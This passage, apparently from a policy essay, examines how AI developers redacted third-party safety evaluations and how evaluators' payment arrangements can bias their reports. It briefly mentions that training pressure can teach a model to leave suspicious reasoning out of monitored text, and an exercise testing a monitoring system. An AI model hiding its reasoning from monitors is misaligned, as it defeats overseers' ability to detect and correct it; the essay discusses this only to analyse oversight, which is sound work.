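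Anthropic made fairly small redactions and marked each one where it occurred. They covered how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR accepted that these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. The only two items it found material were an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed them to judge how capable Opus 4 was and whether the report's argument also covered Opus 4.1.

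METR thought Anthropic was right to keep both items secret, but recommended that the public report at least summarise them. The final version states that Anthropic shared this information with METR. Readers still don't have the estimate, but they know who has seen it, which claims it supports, and that METR could not directly verify it.

METR's review had to pass a publication review by Anthropic, which made no changes. The two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and not judge the conclusions about risk. This worked, but an informal understanding gives an evaluator little protection if a company later takes a different view.

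The review omits Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist, which METR could not publish. According to an appendix, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious reasoning out of the text that people monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had also arranged to question employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

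Some criticism disappears before publication because the developer acts on it. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published one lists nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. Anthropic's report presumably improved, but readers of the final versions can't see how weak the first draft was. METR kept more of this history in later reviews. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews. It recommended reading the review of the February version because that covers the report as METR first received it. METR had access to five passages missing from the public report and again applied its four criteria.

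When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research in May 2026, it had no particular redactions to comment on. But the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Evidence that a developer never includes in its report does not need to be redacted, so marked redactions show only the minimum that is missing, and the actual amount can be much larger.

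### Four private reports behind one public report

None of the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had a right to approve the public text. METR called this a meaningful improvement. It sent the companies a draft as notice a week before publication and made small edits for accuracy or to add information.

A company could still influence the report by leaving the pilot. Until it had approved some non-public information for release, it could leave silently and for any reason. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. As in Dye's model, silence about a company might mean a bad private report or no report at all. The company with the worst private report would have the most reason to leave, so the group that stays to the end may look safer than the group that started.

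Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. The report opens by stating that, apart from the cases it notes, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. A reader could easily conclude that the companies had removed almost nothing.

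METR left out other material on its own initiative. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it said that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a legislator or a large customer might want them. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

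Dropping a weak claim is good practice, but an evaluator who worries about future access may drop weak unflattering claims and keep equally weak flattering ones. The report as a whole could then be too favourable even if every sentence in it were sound. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that this happened. Such a bias would not come from a right to redact, so removing that right would not correct it.

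The freedom from approval did not carry over to METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which again needed OpenAI's consent.

### Late transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research came close to a serious omission when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received fuller transcripts only during the final visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Had they stopped after two days, their report would have relied on partial records even if OpenAI had published it without redactions. The gaps may have been accidental, but they would still have left readers with an incomplete account.

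OpenAI redacted non-public information from the August 2026 report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR had conceded less in 2025, when it said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5 report and Anthropic's review of the sabotage assessment had not changed the tone of either document.

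A company may fairly object if a draft overemphasizes a minor event, and edits for clarity can help everyone. But changes in emphasis are difficult for outsiders to assess because, unlike redactions, they leave no visible gap in the text.

METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. The concern is reasonable, because if a blunt report leads the next three companies to investigate themselves, the public could end up knowing less. But this caution leaves readers of the METR and Redwood report less informed, and they have no way to tell by how much. Even full editorial control would not remove the problem as long as developers can decline to invite anyone.

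### A broad summary of a 61-page report

METR and Redwood worked under much tighter disclosure terms in their three-week pilot at OpenAI, which began in July 2026. The broadcaster CNA reports that OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

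The agreement to publish a summary probably kept more from readers than the right to redact did. Most of the detail would have been left out before OpenAI read the public draft, so it would not count as redacted. A summary was still a sensible choice, because the exercise tested a monitoring system and a full account of how to evade such a system could help an attacker.

The rule against disclosing redactions is harder to justify. A notice such as "OpenAI removed one technical detail, which does not affect our conclusions" would help no attacker. Without one, readers cannot tell an unredacted summary from one that has lost a serious finding. METR and Redwood told readers about the rule when they published the summary in October, so careful readers know that the absence of a notice does not mean nothing was removed. The exercise took place before OpenAI promised editorial independence in September,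 so it is evidence about the older terms.

### Automated research at Anthropic

METR's most heavily redacted report examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because dangerous abilities could appear sooner if AI systems help build their successors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

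The estimate is very uncertain, and METR said the true figure could be 1.3 or 3. A year of progress at the old rate would take about nine months at 1.3 and four months at 3. Anyone planning for the next generation of models would want the evidence that might narrow this range.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. According to METR, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi, the public version omits a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk, because Anthropic removed it. METR could disclose what level of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them.

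Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The public gets only a summary of this data because Anthropic redacted the detailed description. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld a document or figure from METR because it judged the material too sensitive to share.

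The public version does include METR's estimate from Anthropic's private data, a combined index of benchmark scores. By this measure, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress within 12 months. It said it was not confident in this result, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the result. An outside expert who could see why METR changed its view might spot a mistake.

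Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be right, but the unpublished evidence could be informative and still mixed. Infobae reports that researchers at METR and Anthropic had doubts about how to interpret the data. METR acknowledged that the report was not transparent about its evidence, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

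In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said it did so because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what drives the speed-up might show other developers how to achieve it, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

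The road map argument is good. Rivals would very much want a list of the methods that had doubled one company's speed, and a more general description would be much weaker evidence. But the two reasons apply to much the same information, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, so outsiders can't tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone. Anthropic could have shown the withheld analysis to a government body or a second evaluator under similar secrecy, so that someone could check METR's reasoning without informing competitors.

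McCandlish said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. The analysis could fill some of the gaps, but Anthropic can choose which of the withheld figures to release and how to present them. This matters because METR's Ajeya Cotra thought, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

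On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report after reading both the public version and a private one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way. Readers can revise their estimate upward based on that judgement, which reveals no technical secret, whereas an ordinary redaction notice would only have made them less certain.

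These redactions don't necessarily show how Anthropic's newer terms will work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the October agreement allows only limited redactions, in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. McCandlish described the November work as separate from that programme and said it had begun well before. It is unclear how much METR could have published under the October terms. Figures on what drives faster research are not customer data or legal advice, and only some would concern architecture.

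The main cases compare as follows.

| Report | Developer's control over the text | What readers did not get | Could the evaluator say so? | Evaluator's view of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | Checklist details, longer reasoning extracts, context on an interim report | Yes, by category | None on conclusions or tone |
| gpt-oss methodology review, October 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | A comparison with a confidential draft | Yes | None on conclusions |
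| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it and changed nothing | Checklist answers; technical details in Anthropic's own report | Yes | Two redactions in Anthropic's report were material but appropriate |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No approval of the text, but companies could redact non-public information | Supporting details, some unflattering claims, company comparisons | Yes, but METR noted only highly relevant redactions | Nothing important beyond what the report notes |
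| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Non-public information; the original emphasis and tone | Yes, in general terms | Nothing else important removed |
| Pilot at OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI could redact a summary | Detail from a 61-page internal report | Not independently | – |
| Automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Yes | Important findings depended on it |

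### Who judges whether an omission matters

Ranking these reports by how much the developer removed would be a mistake, because a developer could keep redactions low simply by showing evaluators very little. Suppose one evaluator sees 20 pieces of evidence and publishes 18, while another sees 100 and publishes 40. The second report omits 60% of its evidence and the first only 10%, but readers still learn more from the second. METR saw far more at Anthropic in autumn 2026 than it would have in an ordinary pre-release test, and some of what it saw was bound to be more sensitive.

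The last column of the table is harder to interpret because the evaluators are assessing cuts to their own reports. In the 2025 sabotage review, METR compared two versions of a document that Anthropic had written, so Anthropic was not the only judge of the cuts. No one has published a similar comparison for METR's own reports. METR has been unusually frank about its compromises, but it also agreed to them and needs the companies' cooperation for its next assessment.

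An evaluator that has read the full evidence will usually keep the same conclusion after someone deletes part of the evidence from the public version, but readers of that version might have concluded something different had they seen the deleted part. To check, someone could ask a second evaluator for its conclusions from the public version and then show it the full report. If its conclusions changed, the omission mattered. The second evaluator would have to keep the same secrets, and the developer should not choose it.

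## Payment, profit sharing and repeat business

METR takes no fee for assessing risks, but it acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers affected how it designed and wrote its Frontier Risk Report. An evaluator that also depends on a developer's money has more to lose. The form of payment affects how much more, and which findings the evaluator might be tempted to drop.

### What each form of payment encourages

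Developers can reward outside researchers in at least seven ways. Several involve no contract clause about results, but each makes some findings more profitable than others.

| Form of payment | Findings it encourages | Findings it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Whatever the agreed tests produce, good or bad | Leads that need extra time, which the evaluator would have to pay for |
| Free access and computing credits | Results that need heavy use of that developer's models | Anything that might lead the developer to cut off the supply |
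| Payment contingent on the result | Whichever result pays | The opposite result, and "we could not tell" |
| Bounty for each flaw | Separate faults that are quick to demonstrate | Broad design problems, and evidence that a safeguard works |
| Royalty on a tool the contractor built | Faults that the tool detects or repairs | Faults that the tool misses |
| Shares in the developer | Good news, and faults the developer can fix quietly | Anything that would lower the share price if it came out |
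| Hope of further contracts | Useful private advice and reassuring public conclusions | Public criticism |

A fixed fee is the closest to neutral, since the evaluator earns the same whether the model completes 14 of 40 attacks or none. But if a staff member wants three more days to look into a fragment of attack code, the extra work reduces her employer's profit. Paying by the day solves that problem, though the evaluator then earns more from leads that take a long time to resolve.

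An evaluator can come to depend on a developer's credits even though it can't pay salaries with them. If its other research relies on free use of a model, losing the credits would disrupt that research as well as the assessment. Credits from one developer also make its models cheaper to study than a rival's.

Bounties at least pay researchers to report flaws. Suppose a developer pays $10,000 for each way around a safeguard, and a researcher discovers one weakness that makes 20 different attacks work. She earns $200,000 if she reports the attacks separately, but only $10,000 if she explains their common cause. The developer can refuse to pay for duplicates, but then its own staff decide which reports are duplicates. A researcher who tries for a month and fails earns nothing, so she has little reason to record what she tried. Readers would need that record to judge how thoroughly anyone had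 tested the safeguard.

### Paying for what can be counted

The trouble with bounties is an example of a more general problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduce it with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, but opponents prefer a fixed wage because they expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach what the tests cover. The paper's model shows under what conditions a fixed wage is better.

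In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and receives a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. Effort is a burden, but in the main version the burden depends only on total effort, so the worker doesn't mind which task the effort goes into.

Suppose an evaluator's staff spend *t*₁ days on a list of standard tests and *t*₂ days on unexpected leads. The client can count completed tests but can't measure how well the staff follow up leads, so it pays them *β* + *αt*₁, a fixed sum *β* plus a bonus of *α* for each day's worth of tests. The work takes effort *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). If the staff move a day from leads to tests, their effort stays the same and their pay rises by *α*. Any bonus, however small, is therefore enough to make them spend all their time on tests. Without a bonus, they have no reason to prefer either task and can divide their time as the client asks.

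A hypothetical example shows how much a bonus can reduce the value of the work. Suppose that value is *t*₁ × *t*₂, where *t*₁ is the number of days spent on tests and *t*₂ is the number spent following up leads. The two are multiplied because tests establish little without follow-up, and without tests there is nothing to follow up. For a fixed fee, the staff willingly work ten days and split them equally, so the value is 5 × 5 = 25. With a bonus, they work 14 days, all on tests, and the value is zero. If professional pride made them keep two of those days for leads, the value would be 12 × 2 = 24, still slightly less than under the fixed fee, despite four more days of work.

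The client could also pay for leads, perhaps by having an expert grade the notes. The two bonus rates would have to match, or the staff would again put all their time into the better-paid task. But a poor measure makes pay depend partly on luck, and people want compensation for that. In the model, this compensation is ½*rα*²*σ*² for each task, where *α* is the bonus rate, *σ*² is the variance of the measurement error and *r* is how strongly the worker dislikes risk. If the expert's grades have nine times the variance of the test count, and the errors are independent, paying the same rate for both tasks requires ten times as much compensation for risk as paying for tests alone. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be on any task that competes with it for time. A fixed wage can be best even when the client has a good measure of one task.

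Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could pay one contractor per standard test and pay another a flat fee for open-ended investigation.

They advise employers to restrict outside business most strictly where the main work is hardest to measure, so a salesperson on commission can have more freedom than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. In their model, outside business only competes for the worker's time. An evaluator that sells other services to the company it assesses also has a reason to keep that company happy, and its candour is hard to measure, so the argument for restricting its other business is probably stronger.

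### What an adverse report costs the evaluator

A fixed fee removes the link between payment and results only within a single engagement. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and the chance of renewal falls from 90% after a favourable report to 60% after an adverse one. An adverse report then costs the evaluator an expected 0.3 × $1 million = $300,000, even if the developer has made no threats.

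An evaluator that conceals the finding keeps that $300,000 but risks exposure. A 10% chance of exposure would deter concealment only if exposure cost the evaluator more than $3 million, or three years' fees. Below that, the expected penalty is less than the $300,000 gained.

That calculation counts only next year's contract. If the developer has a 90% chance of renewing each year after that, a contract renewed now is worth an expected ten years of fees, or $10 million without discounting. Candour then costs $3 million, and exposure would have to cost more than $30 million. These figures count fees rather than profit. A firm that makes a 20% profit on the contract and could quickly move its staff to other work would lose only a fifth of these amounts. A small evaluator that would have to keep paying idle staff could lose nearly the whole fee.

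Raising the chance of exposure to 50% helps by lowering the one-year threshold from $3 million to $600,000. But exposure must also hurt the evaluator, and it may not if the people who choose evaluators prefer lenient ones, since a reputation for leniency could then attract clients.

A developer that wants to know about its weaknesses may be more willing to rehire an evaluator that found one. But this mainly gives the evaluator a reason to report the weakness privately, and the developer may still prefer an evaluator that leaves it out of the published version.

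Credit ratings provide some evidence that future business matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because companies with more business to offer may differ in other ways too.

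### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

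The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors from a central pool, arranged independent re-checks and, in the second year, paid more for accuracy. Engineering colleges did the re-checks without notice, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.

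| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From 35,000 to 52,500 rupees in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

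False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Under the usual system, many of them gave results just below the legal limit, which were presumably less likely to attract attention than a violation or a suspiciously good result.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

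About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system were also polluting 0.21 standard deviations less, and the dirtiest plants had cut pollution the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for severe violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably not work alone. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, auditors have a reason to be lenient. If auditors expect no re-checks, a plant can bribe whichever auditor it is assigned. A comparison of the two years suggests that accuracy pay had a separate effect, but they note that this evidence is not experimental. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results, because doing the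 work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while average pay rose by only 21,000.

The usual system already had rules that people often propose for AI evaluators. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, false reporting was still widespread while plants chose and paid their auditors.

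The effects measured in Gujarat may not be as large in AI evaluation. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, as some Gujarat auditors seem to have done, so there may be much less false reporting to correct. Pollution readings are also easier to re-check than AI evaluations. A second team can rerun a fixed set of attack tasks on the same version of a model, but it can't easily repeat three weeks of investigation inside a company. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat depended only on pollution readings, although auditors also had to recommend improvements. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, a similar bonus for AI evaluators could improve the standard tests at the expense of their other work.

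In Gujarat, the regulator could also close plants that exceeded the limits or did not submit an audit. Without that power, honest reports might not have reduced pollution.

### How developers pay evaluators

OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as direct payment, subsidised model use or both, and that some decline it. It also said that no payment depends on an assessment's results. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest. It doesn't stop OpenAI from considering those results when it decides whom to hire next, and few companies would promise to ignore a contractor's past work.

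Further access can have the same effect as further fees. thezvi reports that OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment for early 2027, in which Transluce would also learn how test results inform release decisions. This second assessment is valuable to a research nonprofit even without payment. OpenAI could decline to go ahead with it if it disliked the first report, though there is no evidence that it would.

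METR refuses fees for its risk assessments, but it accepts access and tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If one of these companies withdrew them, that would affect METR's other work as well as its next report on that company.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still face questions about its independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. A developer can also influence the text of an unpaid evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and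 that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

#### Accenture and Anthropic

Anthropic has a much closer commercial relationship with Accenture, an embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads that work. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity in this area. Accenture describes the same commitment more broadly, as investment in AI safety. Neither description means that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion for evaluations, but Anthropic does fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic justified this by the work's importance and urgency.

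Anthropic and Accenture were already in business together. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group in which Accenture's staff help customers adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic also describes a joint product for companies that want to develop software with Claude Code, its programming tool. Accenture lists a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, that the two launched together.

Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival. It had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year and serves about 9,000 clients. Even if Anthropic spent its entire $1 billion on Accenture, at $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue. But part of the conflict comes from the two companies' joint products. If a harsh report on Claude reduced Accenture's earnings from those products by $5 million, a promise that the evaluation fee didn't depend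 on results wouldn't offset the loss.

Accenture also has reasons to be honest. It installs Claude in its clients' systems, so it could lose customers over a hidden fault, and it may understand better than a research nonprofit how businesses use the model. These are good reasons to find faults and get Anthropic to repair them, but weaker reasons to tell the public. In their September letter, the evaluators asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, and Accenture's position is hard to reconcile with that condition.

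According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, the agreement isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. More clients would make Faculty less dependent on Anthropic, but would also give it a reason to avoid a reputation for harshness that might worry all of them.

#### Goodfire and OpenAI

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's help with OpenAI's training runs looks much like contract work. Mother Jones quotes Goodfire's plan to use its own "interpretability platform", software for studying the inside of a model.

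A company that develops such a platform has a commercial interest in showing that it works. Goodfire's staff might be quick to report a problem that the platform revealed and less keen to report that it had missed a serious one. OpenAI's researchers may be well placed to notice such an omission. Outside readers would find it harder, and should treat Goodfire's publications as reports by a technology supplier as well as an assessor.

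The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wasn't trying to please a buyer, but the amount shows how large this type of incentive can be. If a favourable relationship raised the chance of a $5 billion sale by one percentage point, that increase would be worth an expected $50 million to shareholders, compared with $300,000 in the yearly contract example.

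#### Profit sharing

Under a profit-sharing agreement, a safety researcher would receive a percentage of what the developer earns. Neither OpenAI's published payment policy nor METR's provides for this, and the announced terms of Anthropic's deal with Accenture don't include it. The closest arrangement is the two companies' joint products, which give Accenture a stake in Claude's sales but are separate from the evaluation contract. Most contracts in the field are private, so profit-sharing agreements could exist without outsiders knowing.

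A small profit share might distort reports less than the hope of renewal. Suppose publishing a finding would cost the developer $30 million in profit. An evaluator with a 0.1% share would lose $30,000, a tenth of what the evaluator lost by reporting candidly in the yearly contract example. The two losses would be equal at a 1% share. A profit share also gives the evaluator a reason to prevent accidents that would be expensive for the developer. It gives no such reason when the harm falls on outsiders who can't make the developer pay, and those are the cases in which the public most needs an independent report.

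### Limits on shares and on dependence

Evaluators often recruit people who have worked at AI companies, because few others have the right experience. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that these recruits may still hold shares in their former employer that they can't yet sell. A researcher who owns $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $40,000 if her finding reduced their value by 2%. Shares in a rival could bias her the other way, since bad news about one developer may send customers to another.

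A ban on all such holdings would be simple to enforce but would exclude some of the best-qualified people. Evaluators could instead keep shareholders off assessments of that company and its close competitors, require them to sell at the first opportunity, and publish the holdings of anyone who remains involved. Disclosure alone is the weakest of these measures because it warns readers that a report may be biased but doesn't help them estimate by how much.

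Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The cooling-off period matters because the hope of a well-paid job at the developer can influence a researcher even when their employer has no conflict of interest. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't choose an auditor for accepting weaker terms.

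Limits on client dependence are harder to design. A rule that no client may provide more than 15% of an evaluator's income would require at least seven clients, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A specialist firm would need income from governments, donors or unrelated work to comply. A large consulting company would comply easily, even if it also sold the developer's products, so the rule could favour firms with a different conflict of interest. The rule would also need to limit an evaluator's other business with the developers it evaluates.

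Koivula and Tlaie use the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. It earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing Enron's accounts, and they say it overlooked signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. They suggest making evaluators rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the UK must. Rotation limits how much an evaluator can gain by pleasing one developer. But the next developer also chooses its own evaluator, so a reputation for leniency would still help an evaluator win work, and the Gujarat auditors reported falsely despite a three-year limit. Each new evaluator also needs time to learn how the company's systems work.

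### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is that a common fund, rather than AI developers, should choose and pay the developers' assessors. Developers would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The proposal is modelled on TÜV, the German inspection system, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

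In the yearly contract example, candour cost $300,000 because the developer decided on renewal. If a fund decided instead, and ignored whether reports were favourable, candour would cost nothing. A fund could also copy more of the Gujarat design by assigning evaluators at random from a qualified list, paying them a flat fee and having a second team repeat a random sample of tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests reserving accuracy bonuses for contracts that consist mainly of tests that can be repeated this way, and paying a fixed fee for open-ended work.

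The Straits Times reports that Anthropic thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Asianet Newsable says that Anthropic will use different arrangements with different evaluators until such a system exists. Paying Accenture directly for now is consistent with that, although a company with a working arrangement may be in less of a hurry to replace it.

Cost is a serious objection to central payment. In Gujarat, centrally paid audits cost nearly twice as much as the average audit under the usual system, because the usual price didn't cover proper measurements. Koivula and Tlaie estimated in 2025 that their formula would raise about $10 million to $50 million from each of the top companies, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation capacity averages at least $200 million a year, four times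 the upper figure. Not all of that will pay for assessments, but it suggests that a fund of the proposed size might be too small to support embedded teams at every developer. Contributions would also rise with capital spending, which may not match how much testing a company needs.

The shortage of expertise is probably harder to solve. Duflo and colleagues could assign auditors at random because dozens of firms could take the same measurements, but few organisations can study a model's internal workings or search for misbehaviour in a large training run. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods for gpt-oss rather than repeat its experiments, partly because few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and technical skill to repeat them. Random assignment would still stop a developer from picking the more lenient evaluator if a specialism had two qualified ones.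 If it had only one, the fund would have no one else to assign and could do little to discipline that evaluator for poor work.

The fund's staff would also need enough expertise to judge evaluators, and people with that expertise often come from developers or from the evaluators themselves. A single fund would have great power over the field, since an evaluator it stopped paying might have no other source of income. Evaluators might therefore avoid methods or conclusions that the fund's managers disliked. Several funds, or one fund alongside government and philanthropic money, would reduce this risk but make the system more expensive to run.

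A voluntary fund also has little power over access. It could assign an evaluator to OpenAI and pay the full cost, but OpenAI could still reject individual staff, withhold documents or leave the scheme. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for developers that retaliate against assessors, and they hope insurers will offer lower premiums to companies that accept credible assessments. An insurer that pays claims after an accident has good reason to want an accurate report. However, a discount that depended on passing the assessment would give the developer another reason to want a favourable result, so the insurer or the fund would need to choose the assessor.

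## Safety findings as public goods and as products

A pooled fund would take the choice of evaluator away from developers, but it would still pay mainly for assessments of particular companies. Much useful safety research has no obvious customer. A technique that made every company's models more reliable could be worth a great deal in total, yet not worth enough to any one company to cover its cost.

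In economics, a *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which others cannot readily be excluded, such as street lighting. Safety research often meets only the first condition, which affects who will pay for it.

### Four outputs compared

In one year, a contractor might produce a method for training models to report when they have broken a rule, a warning that one developer's safeguards fail against a kind of cyberattack, a private set of test questions, and a product that monitors AI agents for suspicious behaviour.

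An alignment method works as well for five developers as for one. Its owner can keep it secret or perhaps patent it, but if the owner publishes it without a patent, anyone can use it, and it becomes a public good in the full sense. If the owner was the only developer offering safer models, it loses that advantage once its rivals can do the same.

Any number of people can use a safety warning without using it up, and it is hard to keep from those who haven't paid, because the first buyer can repeat it in one sentence. But the attack details behind the warning may do more harm as they spread.

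A test set loses value as copies of it spread, but running it on another model doesn't use it up, so the owner can keep the questions private and sell the scores. Similarly, another copy of the monitoring product costs almost nothing to make, but the seller can charge a licence fee or run the software on its own servers. Economists call such products club goods because many people can share them and the owner can still exclude others.

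| Output | Does sharing reduce its value? | Can the owner keep others out? | What the owner can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment method | Not to users, but the owner loses an advantage over rivals | Only by secrecy or a patent | Exclusive use, or a licence |
| Warning about a model | Usually not, but attack details can cause harm | Only until someone repeats it | Private advice, or silence |
| Private test set | Yes, if copies of the questions spread | Yes | Scores |
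| Monitoring product | Mostly not, unless attackers learn how to evade it | Yes | Licences and support |

A contractor can build an ordinary business on the last two, but would struggle to build one on warnings unless it sold them to the companies they concerned. If the market alone decided what safety research to fund, it would therefore probably produce many tools and few public findings.

### A finding that no developer will buy alone

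Suppose a finding costs 10 to produce and is worth 4 to each of four developers, perhaps because it saves their engineers some work, and another 20 to the public in accidents avoided. Its total value is 36, so producing it would bring a net gain of 26. But no developer will pay 10 for it, because each gains only 4.

The four developers could split the cost of 10, each paying 2.5 and gaining 1.5. Three of them could also fund the finding without the fourth, each paying 3.33 and gaining 0.67, while the fourth gains 4 and pays nothing. Each developer would therefore prefer that the other three pay. But if two hold out, the remaining two won't fund the finding, because it is worth only 8 to them combined.

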